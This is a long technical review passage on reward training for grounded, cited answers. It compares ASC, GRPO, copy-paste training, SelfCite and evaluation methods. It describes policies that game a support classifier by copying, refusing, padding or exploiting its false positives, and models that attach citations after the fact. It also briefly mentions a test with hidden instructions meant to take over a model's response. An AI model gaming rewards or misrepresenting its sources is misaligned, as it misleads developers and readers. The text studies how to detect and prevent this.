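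The credit also depends on the classifier's confidence. If *p* is its probability that the passages support the sentence, and κ is the threshold of 0.5, then

credit = 1 − ln *p* / ln κ if *p* is above κ, and 0 otherwise

A sentence with a probability of 0.6 scores 0.26, one with 0.9 scores 0.85, and one with 0.99 scores 0.99. Any sentence that fails a test scores 0.

ASC then calculates an advantage for each sentence. It takes the sentence's credit, subtracts the mean credit of all the sentences in all the sampled answers to the question, and divides by the standard deviation of those credits. Suppose the policy writes two answers of three sentences each. The classifier accepts every sentence in answer 1, but one is copied. Answer 2 has one unsupported sentence. The supported authored sentences all pass the vacuity test and each receive a credit of 0.85.

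| Sentences | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1: two supported, authored | +1 | +0.71 |
| Answer 1: one copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| Answer 2: two supported, authored | −1 | +0.71 |
| Answer 2: one unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO makes the copied sentence more likely and the two good sentences in answer 2 less likely. It also encourages shorter answers, since deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the reward of answer 2 from 0.67 to 1. Under ASC, deleting that sentence would not raise the credit of the other two.

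The same thing happens with real answers. Of the sentences in the untrained models' samples whose probability GRPO would change, it would make 72.0% of the copied ones, 58.8% of the vacuous ones and 75.5% of the authored ones with real support more likely. It therefore hardly distinguishes copied sentences from authored ones with real support.

The vacuity test in ASC adds one check per authored sentence and needs no extra model. Training a nine-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on eight H100 GPUs, two of which ran the classifier.

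### What ASC changed

Pham and colleagues trained four models with three to nine billion parameters on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested each model on those two datasets and on ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows averages over the five datasets for two of the models. The "sentence reward" also compares individual sentences, but it has no copy or vacuity test and gives every accepted sentence the same credit.

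| Model and training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied | Vacuous | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, none | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |
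| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 17.9% | 1.06 | 38.0% | 24.2% | 4.7% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 12.5% | 1.10 | 41.3% | 25.5% | 4.0% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 12.2% | 1.41 | 15.5% | 29.6% | 7.0% |
| Sentence reward | 10.7% | 1.04 | 42.6% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| ASC | 10.9% | 1.57 | 24.8% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

ASC was the only method that both lowered the error rate of authored sentences and increased the number of supported ones in all 20 combinations. At the median, the error rate fell by 38% and the number of supported authored sentences rose by 46%.

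Answers to a question about California's tax on lottery winnings illustrate the difference. According to the passage, the state does not tax winnings from its own lottery but does tax winnings from elsewhere. The untrained Qwen3.5-4B began with the overly broad claim that California does not tax lottery winnings. The model trained with either penalty responded that the passages didn't contain the answer. The model trained with the sentence reward copied part of the passage. The ASC version correctly paraphrased the rule and added the federal withholding rates.

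The 38% figure describes the error rate, which falls when a model adds correct sentences even if it removes no wrong ones. Counts from Gemma-4-31B, the judge behind the error rates, imply that the number of unsupported authored sentences per answer fell by a median of only about 11%, and the fall was statistically significant in 4 of the 20 combinations. ASC's answers therefore contain noticeably more supported material but only slightly fewer errors.

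The absolute error rates also depend on an unusually low cutoff. A sentence counts as an error only if Gemma's probability of "yes, supported" is below 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Pham and colleagues chose this value to match human labels on half of RAGTruth. On the other half, Gemma with this cutoff reached a balanced accuracy of 81, against 75 for the classifier used in the reward. The comparisons between methods are probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

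Human annotators confirmed the direction of the result. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they judged one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version, without knowing which was which. They found 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of ASC's, a relative drop of 25%, compared with the 38% drop measured with Gemma for the same model and dataset.

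Two judge models also compared whole answers and rated ASC about equal to the untrained models, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. People were somewhat more favorable, preferring ASC in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model in 12, and calling the rest ties. The sentence reward also nearly tied with the untrained models (49.5% and 48.0%), so ASC appears only slightly better than the sentence reward in overall quality. The two penalties did clearly worse, although both raised the training reward about as much as ASC did.

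Removing parts of ASC, one at a time, on Qwen3.5-9B showed what each contributes:

- Without the copy test, copying rose from 22.2% to 33.3%, above the untrained model's level.
- Without the vacuity test, the vacuous share rose from 13.3% to 19.1%, and the error rate on ExpertQA doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%.
- With one advantage for the whole answer, the model wrote more supported sentences (3.3 per answer instead of 3.0), but its error rate rose on four of the five datasets.
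- With the same credit for every accepted sentence, the error rate rose on all five.

### What ASC leaves unsolved

The copy test only compares strings of words, so a policy could pass it by changing a few words in a copied sentence, which would then count as authored. ASC's models don't seem to have done this. They wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained models in 17 of the 20 combinations, and their sentences did not cluster just below the threshold. Longer training might still lead models to make such edits.

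ASC also doesn't make the classifier more accurate. If the classifier accepts the sentence that gives Pelé's total to Messi, that sentence still earns credit. Such errors may matter more with ASC, because only authored sentences earn credit, and unsupported claims are most common in those sentences.

ASC also discourages correct refusals. Gemma classified 85.4% of the untrained models' refusals as cases where the passages lacked the answer. The ASC versions answered most of those questions anyway, but the judge generally preferred the refusals, and ASC's answers won only 32.3% of 181 comparisons. Trust-Align has the opposite fault, and Pham and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, though they haven't tested this.

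As in EvidenceRL, the reward doesn't depend on which passage a sentence cites, and this is the largest gap for a developer who needs citations. Adding a citation reward could change how much the policy copies, so the developer would need to measure copying again. The experiments only cover models with up to nine billion parameters. Each competing method was also trained only once, so some of the smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

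### When copying is wanted

Some researchers train models to copy more. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, observe, as Pham does, that answers with more copied text contain fewer unsupported claims, and conclude that developers should encourage copying. They argue that a quotation is its own evidence because the reader can find the same words in the source.

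Starting from only 365 questions with passages, they prompted models to write answers that copied heavily from the passages. The models did this by putting relevant sentences in a sensible order, by linking such sentences with short transitions, or by revising a draft until it copied enough while still reading well. They then filtered the answers for support, copying, relevance and fluency, and used DPO to train models to prefer the remaining answers to ordinary ones.

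On FaithEval, whose passages deliberately contradict well-known facts, an answer counts as correct if it follows the passage. The trained models scored 89.3% to 92.8%, which was 12.2 to 24.5 points above the best competing method for each model. The comparison favored the trained models because 241 of the 365 training examples came from FaithEval, although not from the part used for testing. On ConFiQA, which was not in the training data, Llama-3-8B still scored 5 to 9 points higher than the best competitor that also hadn't trained on that dataset.

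These results show that the models learned to rely on the passages over their own memory. Copying may not have been the cause, because the training pairs also marked final answers as correct or incorrect wherever a reference answer was available. The results also don't show whether long copied answers serve readers well, because the tests of the trained models scored only short answers. Strict copying made the text less fluent in some cases. With Mistral-7B, answers assembled from reordered sentences had an average perplexity of 47.3, compared with 21.0 for the revised drafts (lower values mean more predictable, usually smoother text).

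Which view is right depends on what the answer is for. Exact wording is valuable for a drug dose, a contract clause or a disputed statement, but less useful when the reader needs several sources combined or a technical page explained. Pham and colleagues accept that quotation is preferable in some applications and say the ordinary support reward already suits those applications. That seems too optimistic, since plain GRPO's copied answers lost 18 points of exact match. A developer who wants quotations still has to reward relevance and completeness, much as Long and colleagues did in their filter. A model that quotes faithfully will also repeat its sources' mistakes, a risk they acknowledge.

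### Why training amplifies the classifier's mistakes

A policy can raise its reward by copying, even when the classifier is right. It can also exploit false positives, and how much harm these do depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern.

Random errors are fairly harmless. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO with a checker that accepts every good answer with the same probability and every bad answer with another. What matters is the difference between the two:

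*J* = share of good answers accepted − share of bad answers accepted

Training eventually removes the bad answers if *J* is above zero, with noise only slowing the process, but the bad answers take over if *J* is below zero. Researchers saw the same switch at zero when they added random errors to the rewards of a small model that wrote Python code. The lenient classifier from the earlier examples has a *J* of 0.65 (0.85 − 0.20). TRUE's T5 has a *J* of only 0.09 on ExpertQA, so in theory training would still work, but at about a seventh of the speed.

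Real classifiers' errors follow a pattern. Suppose the lenient classifier accepts every unsupported sentence of one kind, such as those that match the passage except for a wrong name, and rejects all other unsupported sentences. If that kind makes up a fifth of unsupported sentences, the average false-positive rate is still 20%. The table shows what happens if each round of training multiplies the share of every kind of sentence by its acceptance rate and then rescales the total to 100%.

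| Round | Supported | Wrong name, accepted | Other unsupported | Share the classifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 8% | 32% | 59% |
| 1 | 86% | 14% | 0% | 87% |
| 5 | 77% | 23% | 0% | 88% |
| 13 | 48% | 52% | 0% | 93% |

The first round helps a great deal because it removes the errors that the classifier detects. After that, the accepted share keeps rising while the supported share falls, because the classifier accepts the wrong names more reliably than it accepts correct sentences. The average *J* of 0.65 does not indicate that this will happen. Real training is less regular, but the example shows why early improvement in a run does not guarantee a good result at the end.

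Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in experiments on general helpfulness. A reward model with six billion parameters stood in for human judgment, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it. When the researchers optimized answers against an imitation, the score from the original rose at first and later declined. For choosing the best of *n* samples, the original's score followed

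gain = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β (unrelated to the earlier symbols) depend on the imitation's size and training data. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at *d* = 2 and return to zero at *d* = 4. Picking the best of eight samples gives a *d* of about 1.1, and reaching 2 would take about 150 samples. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve with the same general shape, but it has no such natural limit, since the policy keeps moving away from its starting point with every update. This is a further reason to expect less trouble from a single round of filtering.

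Larger imitations trained on more data led to higher peak scores. A KL penalty acted roughly like stopping training earlier and did not improve the best score at a given distance, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

Even before the peak, part of the gain in score isn't real. If the score is the true quality plus independent random error, choosing high scores also selects for lucky errors. When the two vary equally, and quality follows a normal distribution, only half of the expected gain is real. The ALCE experiment that kept the best of ChatGPT's four answers came close to this proportion on ASQA. Random error of this kind shrinks the true gain but can't turn it into a loss unless the errors follow a pattern or the score leaves out something that matters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the stage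 at which a higher score means a lower true reward. By that definition, plain GRPO overoptimized Qwen if the aim was to answer the question, but not if it was only to have fewer unsupported sentences.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls slowly as its size grows. A policy can then get a very high average reward from a few extreme answers while staying close to the starting model and being no more useful. Pham and colleagues cite this result as background, but Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure, and a support share can't exceed 1. The KL penalty failed in Pham's experiments because copying and refusing score well and are already likely under the starting model.

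Developers can try to correct for the classifier's errors during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts GRPO for a checker's false positive and false negative rates, and reports better results on reasoning tasks. But this kind of correction is better suited to random errors, because an average error rate can't be used to identify the sentences with wrong names in the example above.

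Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain why patterned errors are so hard to remove. They study a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The wrong answers' share of all accepted answers grows for two reasons. First, the larger their current share, the more they shape the next update. Second, what the policy learns from correct and wrongly accepted answers overlaps, so an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones may favor wrongly accepted ones even more. When a model answers from passages, moving closer to their wording could have this second effect, because it improves many sentences but also helps wrong ones pass a classifier that relies on shared words.

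They also prove that nothing recorded during such training, including every answer, score and gradient, can show which accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if all of them were correct. No method using the record alone can therefore be guaranteed to reduce the wrong answers without also reducing correct ones. Additional labels can supply the missing information. In their experiments with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on checking some accepted answers reversed the decline. A developer who trains with a factual-consistency model therefore has to repeat the audit of accepted sentences while training runs.

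## What a supported citation leaves unproven

Suppose the classifier made no mistakes, so that every audit came back clean. Its label would still answer only one question: whether the cited passages support the sentence. An answer about football records could pass on every sentence and still mislead the reader:

- The source may be false or out of date. A page from 2011 supports "Gerd Müller holds the record for goals in a single year, with 85", but Lionel Messi passed that total in 2012.
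- The passages may not answer the question. If the user asked who has scored the most goals ever, an accurate sentence about Müller's best year doesn't help.
- The answer may omit a qualification or a conflicting source. Passage [1] supports "FIFA recognises Pelé's 1,281 goals as the highest total", but it adds that a statistics foundation puts him third.
- The model may have written the sentence from memory and then attached a passage that happens to fit.

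### False sources and weak retrieval

Aly and colleagues tested how much improving citations also improves the accuracy of answers. They had CaLF, their model trained on filtered answers, write biographies, then measured citation recall and FActScore. FActScore is the share of a biography's individual facts that a reference source supports. They also tried a version that abstained when no passage's title matched the person's name.

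| Training | Citation recall | FActScore | FActScore with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four examples | 69.3 | 78.7 | 86.1 |
| CaLF | 92.7 | 83.4 | 88.9 |

CaLF's citation recall was nine points higher than its FActScore, even though recall should be the harder test, since a sentence counts only if the cited passages support all of it. Aly and colleagues suspect that the retriever often found the wrong pages. If it finds a page about someone with a similar name, that page can support every sentence of the biography even though the biography describes the wrong person.

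CaLF's recall was 23 points higher than that of the model trained on four examples, but its FActScore was less than five points higher. Comparing the person's name with the page titles raised FActScore by 5.5 points for CaLF and 7.4 for the other model, without further training. However, some people then get no biography, which FActScore allows for.

Weak retrieval can also make answers less useful. Human raters compared the two models on 30 answers each from three datasets, scoring informativeness from 1 to 5.

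| Dataset | Citation F1, four examples | Citation F1, CaLF | Informativeness, four examples | Informativeness, CaLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 65.2 | 93.7 | 4.07 | 4.67 |
| ELI5 | 68.7 | 82.7 | 4.13 | 3.30 |
| Biographies | 84.3 | 97.3 | 4.60 | 4.87 |

On ELI5, citations improved but the answers became less informative. Aly and colleagues attribute this to the retriever, which matched keywords in a large, noisy collection of web pages. When the passages contained little useful information, CaLF still reported their contents accurately instead of using what it had learned in training. The other two datasets don't show this trade-off, so better retrieval would probably remove much of it. A classifier given only a sentence and its passages can't detect that the answer has become less informative.

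An answer can also be wrong when the evidence is relevant. Tamo and colleagues' figures for heart diagnoses imply that 16% to 34% of the diagnoses by their eight untrained models were wrong even though the patient's record supported the reasoning. In some of these cases, the NLI model may have wrongly judged the reasoning to be supported. But reasoning can describe a patient's symptoms correctly and still lead to the wrong diagnosis, because the same symptoms often fit several illnesses.

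### What the answer leaves out

Citation recall and precision cover only the sentences in the answer, so leaving out a qualification doesn't lower the score and can even raise it, as when RLEF's policies dropped details from their summaries. CaLF's fact lists would reveal the omission only if they included the missing qualification.

A developer could look for conflicts by checking each sentence against the passages it doesn't cite, using an NLI model that distinguishes passages that contradict a claim from those that don't address it. This would flag "Pelé has scored the most goals" if another passage put him third. It would miss the sentence about FIFA's count, because the foundation's ranking doesn't contradict what FIFA recognises. To catch that omission, a judge would have to compare the whole answer with all the passages and decide what a reader needs to know.

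Citations can also miss the part of a sentence that matters most. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the question is how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", which add nothing to the question, but none on "three months". Easy citations like these can make an average over all citations look good.

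### Citations attached afterwards

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to write it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and one passage says it is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites that passage. It may have taken the answer from the passage, or it may have learned it in earlier training and then found a passage that agreed. The output is the same in both cases, so even a perfect factual-consistency model would accept the citation either way.

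The harm from this post-rationalization is mostly indirect, because the reader can check the sentence either way. A model that starts from memory needs only one passage that agrees, and it may skip passages that disagree. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where documents are hard to check and readers may take a citation as evidence that the model worked from the source.

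To look for this behavior, they tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for retrieval-augmented generation, on Natural Questions:

1. The model answers a question from five passages, with citations.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document.
3. The model answers again with the altered document among its passages.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites that document for the same phrase.

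When Wallat and colleagues added words to a document, the model cited it in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. They take this as a sign that the model picks citations by matching words, but they didn't test their assumption that the added words don't change how the model arrives at its answer.

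*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control that used the same passages without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the claim that he plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still among the passages.

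The citation moved to a relevant but previously uncited passage for 14.0% of sentences on Natural Questions, 14.8% on Hagrid, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The control rate was zero by design because the model had not cited those passages for those sentences before.

The Qwen model's 14.0% is far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found for Command R+ on the same dataset. The difference in models is only one possible reason. Command R+ could give several citations for a phrase, so it could add the altered document without dropping the original, while the Qwen model had to choose one citation per sentence. Wallat and colleagues also seem to have counted only answers in which the original phrase reappeared.

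The control also shows that a raw citation rate can mislead when the model already cites the passage elsewhere in its answer. When any citation in the answer counted, the Qwen model cited the passage 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and every time without them. When only citations in the matching sentence counted, planting the words changed the rate by 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues say they looked for citations of the original phrase, so their 55% may not have this problem, but they had no control to confirm it.

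Neither experiment proves that the answers came from memory. The planted words are in the altered passage, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to use the passages. The paper on the Qwen test acknowledges this, and no cases were checked by hand. A perfect classifier would also reject the citation of the Batman summary, because four added words don't support the claim about the film. The tests do show that matching words can determine which passage a model cites. If that passage happens to support the sentence, the classifier can't detect that the model chose it by matching words.

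Rewarding correct answers didn't reduce the problem in the search agents discussed earlier, and a third agent, R-Search, was three points worse than its base model on RAGTruth. The study proposes planting words during reinforcement learning and penalizing the policy when its citation follows them, but nobody has tested this. Because the study always planted the words at the end of a passage, a policy might learn to ignore the ends of passages, so a developer should vary where the words appear.

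### Removing the passage

A more direct test of whether a model used a passage is to remove it and see whether the sentence becomes less likely. For a sentence *s*, all supplied passages *P* and cited passages *C*, the effect is

drop = log *p*(*s* | *P*) − log *p*(*s* | *P* without *C*)

*p*(*s* | *P*) is the model's probability of writing *s* when given *P*, with the question and the earlier part of the answer unchanged. If removing *C* lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.05, the log probability drops by 2.08. If the probability falls only to 0.38, the log probability drops by 0.05, and the model would probably have written the sentence without *C*.

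*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to find which sentences in the passages led to a statement. Removing one sentence at a time would be slow for long passages, so the method makes 32 versions of the text, each missing a random half or so of the sentences, and records how likely the language model is to generate the original statement from each version. It then fits a linear model that predicts this likelihood from which sentences are present. A sentence's weight in that linear model is its influence score.

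The ContextCite experiments used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. Removing the sentences ContextCite scored highest lowered the statement's probability at least as much as removing those chosen by alternatives such as the model's attention weights or similarity of meaning. In another test, the text contained hidden instructions meant to take over the model's response. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

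Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turn the effect of removal into a training signal. They add a second measure, which asks whether the cited text is enough by itself:

hold = log *p*(*s* | *C*) − log *p*(*s* | *P*)

reward = drop + hold = log *p*(*s* | *C*) − log *p*(*s* | *P* without *C*)

In the earlier example, if the probability is 0.30 with only *C* present, the hold is −0.29 and the reward is 1.79. Computing the reward requires two runs of the language model for each set of citations but no separate classifier.

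For each sentence in an answer, the method samples ten sets of citations and keeps the one with the highest reward, leaving the sentence itself unchanged. It then trains the model to prefer the improved citations to the original ones, using a variant of DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the model. The table shows average results on five datasets for LongCite-8B, a model already trained to cite.

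| Method | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Best of ten | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Trained on pairs | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Trained, then best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |

Answer correctness hardly changed in training, going from 69.6 to 69.8. Both measures contributed on HotpotQA, where choosing citations by drop alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, by hold alone to 67.0, and by their sum to 68.8.

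The set of citations this reward ranks highest out of ten also tends to include slightly more text, so a model trained to prefer it can learn to cite more instead of citing better. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by equalizing the amount of text in each pair of preferred and rejected citations, mostly by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected ones. Removing this step lowered F1 on HotpotQA from 71.5 to 60.5, below the untrained model's score. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 also lowered F1, to 64.4, and made the citations more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

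These F1 scores are based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the citations supported the sentences. The gains therefore show that rewarding a model for citing the sources it used can improve support, but not that its citations became more faithful. The sources a model uses and the sources that support its answer do seem to overlap a great deal. ContextCite picks sources only for their influence on the answer, yet its citations for Llama-3.1-8B's answers had an average F1 of 68.9 on the same benchmark.

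### What removal misses

A small drop doesn't always mean that a citation is decoration. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe several cases where the method can mislead:

- **Known facts.** If the model learned in earlier training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, removing the passage changes little.
- **Duplicate sources.** If two passages contain the same fact, removing one leaves the other. SelfCite's reward would then favor citing both, even if one is enough.
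- **Earlier sentences.** After "He was born in 1990", the sentence "He is 34 years old" stays likely without any passage, because the date is already in the answer.
- **Changed meaning.** Removing a sentence can change whom "he" refers to in the next one, so the remaining text states something different.

A large drop can also mislead, because it shows that the passage influenced the model's output, not that it supports the claim. Without passage [1], the model would be much less likely to write that Messi scored 1,281 goals, so the citation would do well on this test even though the claim names the wrong player.

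### Combining removal with a classifier

A factual-consistency model would catch the Messi error, and removal would identify supported citations that may have had no influence on the answer. Together they separate four cases:

| | Large drop | Small drop |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The model probably used the passage | Memory, a duplicate source or an earlier sentence may explain it |
| **Unsupported** | The model probably misread the passage | The claim probably came from elsewhere |

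Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find the sentences that most influenced Llama-3-8B's answers, using 1,000 answers from each of two datasets. They then asked the same model whether those sentences showed each answer to be correct. The model distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better with these sentences than with the full text. Some of the improvement may come from the shorter input, since shorter text also helped the model answer the original questions.

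For training, a developer could use the classifier to discard unsupported sentences, then use removal to choose among the citations that pass. Discarding every supported sentence with a small drop would be too strict, because it would also discard well-known facts and facts with several good sources. It would be better to audit those sentences.

Rewarding whole answers for becoming much less likely when the cited passage is removed would be riskier. A long sentence copied from the passage becomes far less likely without it, so the reward would probably encourage copying again. SelfCite avoids this by keeping the sentences fixed and changing only their citations.

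## Checking whether the training worked

A higher score from the training classifier is weak evidence of better grounding, because a model can earn it by copying, saying less or repeating errors that the classifier misses. A developer has to compare the trained model with the untrained one by other means, on the same questions and passages. A practical order is:

1. Score both models' answers with a held-out evaluator, meaning a classifier, judge model or human rater that played no part in training. It should differ from the training classifier in architecture and training data.
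2. Measure copying, length, vacuous sentences, refusals and correctness on the same answers.
3. Score some deliberately bad answers, to learn which scores they can still raise.
4. Have people check a sample of sentences against their sources.
5. Repeat the tests on a dataset that played no part in training.

The automatic steps take little compute. Pham and colleagues needed about two hours on two GPUs to evaluate a model on five datasets, far less than they needed to train one of their larger models.

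### Why the evaluator must be different

The classifier used in training can't detect the errors that the model learned from it. In the earlier example of repeated training, the classifier accepted every sentence with a certain kind of wrong name, and these sentences gradually came to make up most of the model's output. Suppose a second classifier accepts 85% of supported sentences, half of the sentences with these wrong names, and 20% of other unsupported sentences.

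| Round | Actually supported | Accepted by the training classifier | Accepted by the second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 59% | 61% |
| 1 | 86% | 87% | 80% |
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 77% |
| 13 | 48% | 93% | 67% |

On the starting model's answers, the second classifier is less accurate than the training classifier because it accepts 26% of unsupported sentences, compared with 20%. But after the first round, its score falls along with the true share of supported sentences, while the training classifier's score keeps rising. An evaluator can therefore be useful without being very accurate, as long as its mistakes differ from the training classifier's.

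An experiment by Aly and colleagues shows how much using the same classifier for filtering and scoring can inflate a result. They trained CaLF, their filtering method, with four different classifiers as the filter, one of which was TRUE's T5. Each time, they scored the citations on ASQA with TRUE's T5. The benchmark score in the table is the percentage of cases in which a classifier ranks a supported example above an unsupported one.

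| Classifier used as the filter | Benchmark score | Citation F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 304 million parameters | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| TRUE's T5, also the evaluator | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| AlignScore | 84.8 | 74.0 |
| TrueTeacher | 87.8 | 77.7 |

Among the other three, a better benchmark score went with a higher citation F1. TRUE's T5 reached a citation F1 of 81.9, roughly 8 points above the value of about 73.4 given by a straight line between DeBERTa and AlignScore. Aly and colleagues conclude that the evaluator's biases most likely affected the result. In that case, the T5 would have accepted some unsupported sentences as training data and then accepted similar ones in the test.

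The experiment was small, with four classifiers, one dataset and only 32 filtered answers for training, and it left out the weighted loss. TrueTeacher's result may also be too high, because TrueTeacher is a T5 model of the same size as the evaluator. Without that result, the evidence that better classifiers give better citations is a 1.5-point difference between DeBERTa and AlignScore, which could easily be chance. The 8-point excess is harder to dismiss, though its exact size is uncertain.

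Aly and colleagues used AlignScore for their main results partly because its architecture and training data differ from the evaluator's. But both were trained on some NLI data, so they may share some errors.

### When the gain shrinks under a second evaluator

Tamo and colleagues made a similar check on EvidenceRL, their reinforcement learning method for heart diagnoses. The reward came from an NLI model trained on medical text. They then rescored the outputs of five language models with DeBERTa-v3-large, a general NLI model. The table shows the smallest and largest changes across the five, in percentage points.

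| Share of diagnoses | Change under the training classifier | Change under the second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | +5.3 to +29.8 | +1.0 to +16.0 |
| Wrong and contradicted by the record | −1.5 to −13.4 | −0.3 to −1.8 |
| Supported, among correct diagnoses | +5.9 to +19.5 | +1.0 to +15.5 |

Every change went in the same direction under both evaluators. But under the second evaluator, the largest gain in correct, supported diagnoses was only about half as big, and contradicted diagnoses barely fell.

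Tamo and colleagues suggest that the changes are smaller because DeBERTa had no biomedical training. This is plausible, since a general model may fail to detect that a clinical finding supports a diagnosis, and would then leave many cases undecided both before and after training. But leakage would also shrink the gains, and the reported figures can't separate the two explanations. A second medical NLI model or a few hundred labels from doctors could do so. If the training classifier makes more false positives on the trained model's answers than on the untrained model's, some of the gain comes from leakage.

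Scores in the first row of the table also rise when diagnoses become more accurate, so the last row, which covers only correct diagnoses, is a better measure of grounding. In that row, the second evaluator still found a gain for every model, but it was only one point for at least one model.

Tamo and colleagues also argue that scoring every method with the same grounding model keeps the comparison fair, because any bias affects all methods equally. This holds only for methods that weren't trained on that model's scores. EvidenceRL was, so unlike the untrained models, it could have learned to exploit the grounding model's mistakes. In their legal tests, a DeBERTa model supplied both the reward and the reported grounding scores, so those gains still need an independent check.

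### What to measure besides support

A different evaluator won't reveal copying, because copied sentences really are supported. A developer therefore also needs measurements of the answers themselves.

Pham and colleagues compare the trained model with the untrained one. They flag the trained model if its share of copied words, vacuous sentences or refusals is more than three percentage points higher, or if its answers have less than 85% as many words. When they compared ASC with three other methods, this rule flagged the others in 55 of 60 cases and never flagged ASC. With a margin of ten points instead of three, it would have flagged only 29 of the 60. The developer should choose the margin before seeing the results, since a wide margin can let a bad model pass.

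Correctness is easy to measure when the reference answers are short, because a program can search for them. For longer references, Pham and colleagues had the judge model Gemma-4-31B list the key points and check which ones each answer conveyed. The untrained models covered 45.0% of the points on average, and the ASC versions covered 46.8%. Models trained with the copy penalty covered only 31.4%, although their training reward had risen from 83.5 to 90.2.

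A developer should count refusals separately for questions that the passages answer and questions that they don't, because a single refusal rate can stay the same while the model gets worse on both. A judge model can label each test question as answerable or unanswerable from its passages, and the developer can reuse the labels for every version of the model.

A judge model can also compare whole answers, but it may prefer quoted or longer text. Pham and colleagues tested their instructions to the judge on pairs built from the untrained models' answers:

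- **Copying.** One answer quoted a passage and the other gave the same content in the model's own words. The judge preferred the quotation 47.2% of the time, close to the ideal of 50%.
- **Padding.** One answer repeated a point. The judge preferred it 15.5% of the time.
- **Errors.** One answer had a supported sentence replaced by an unsupported one. The judge preferred the intact answer 99.3% of the time.

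The researchers fixed the instructions before judging any trained model's answers, and counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer when the pair was shown in either order. A second judge, from Mistral, preferred the quotation 62.9% of the time with the same instructions. A developer should run these tests on every judge, because instructions that work for one may not work for another.

### Deliberately bad baselines

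Any set of scores may have a gap that a trained model could exploit. To look for such gaps, Aly and colleagues scored several kinds of bad answers on ASQA alongside their own model's answers. Some of these baselines copy the retrieved passages as the answer, and others keep CaLF's sentences but change every citation.

| Answers | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Tokens |
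|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaLF | 80.1 | 39.9 | 84.1 | 83.8 | 71 |
| All passages, copied whole | 11.8 | 50.6 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 628 |
| First 100 tokens of the passages | 16.2 | 22.8 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 100 |
| CaLF, citing only passage [1] | 80.1 | 39.9 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 71 |
| CaLF, citing every passage | 80.1 | 39.9 | 75.6 | 36.4 | 71 |
| CaLF, trained without the end token | 20.2 | 46.9 | 71.1 | 81.7 | 256 |

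Copying the passages whole scores higher than CaLF on correctness and on both citation measures. The problem shows only in fluency and length. Correctness counts only the expected facts in an answer, so longer answers tend to score higher. The last row shows the same effect in a model that never learned to end its answers.

The fluency score, MAUVE, compares the whole set of answers with human reference answers. It is sensitive to length and style, so it detects wholesale copying, but it doesn't measure how well an answer reads. GPT-4 scored only 38.4 on ELI5. A direct count of copied words is a better test for a trained model that copies half of its sentences.

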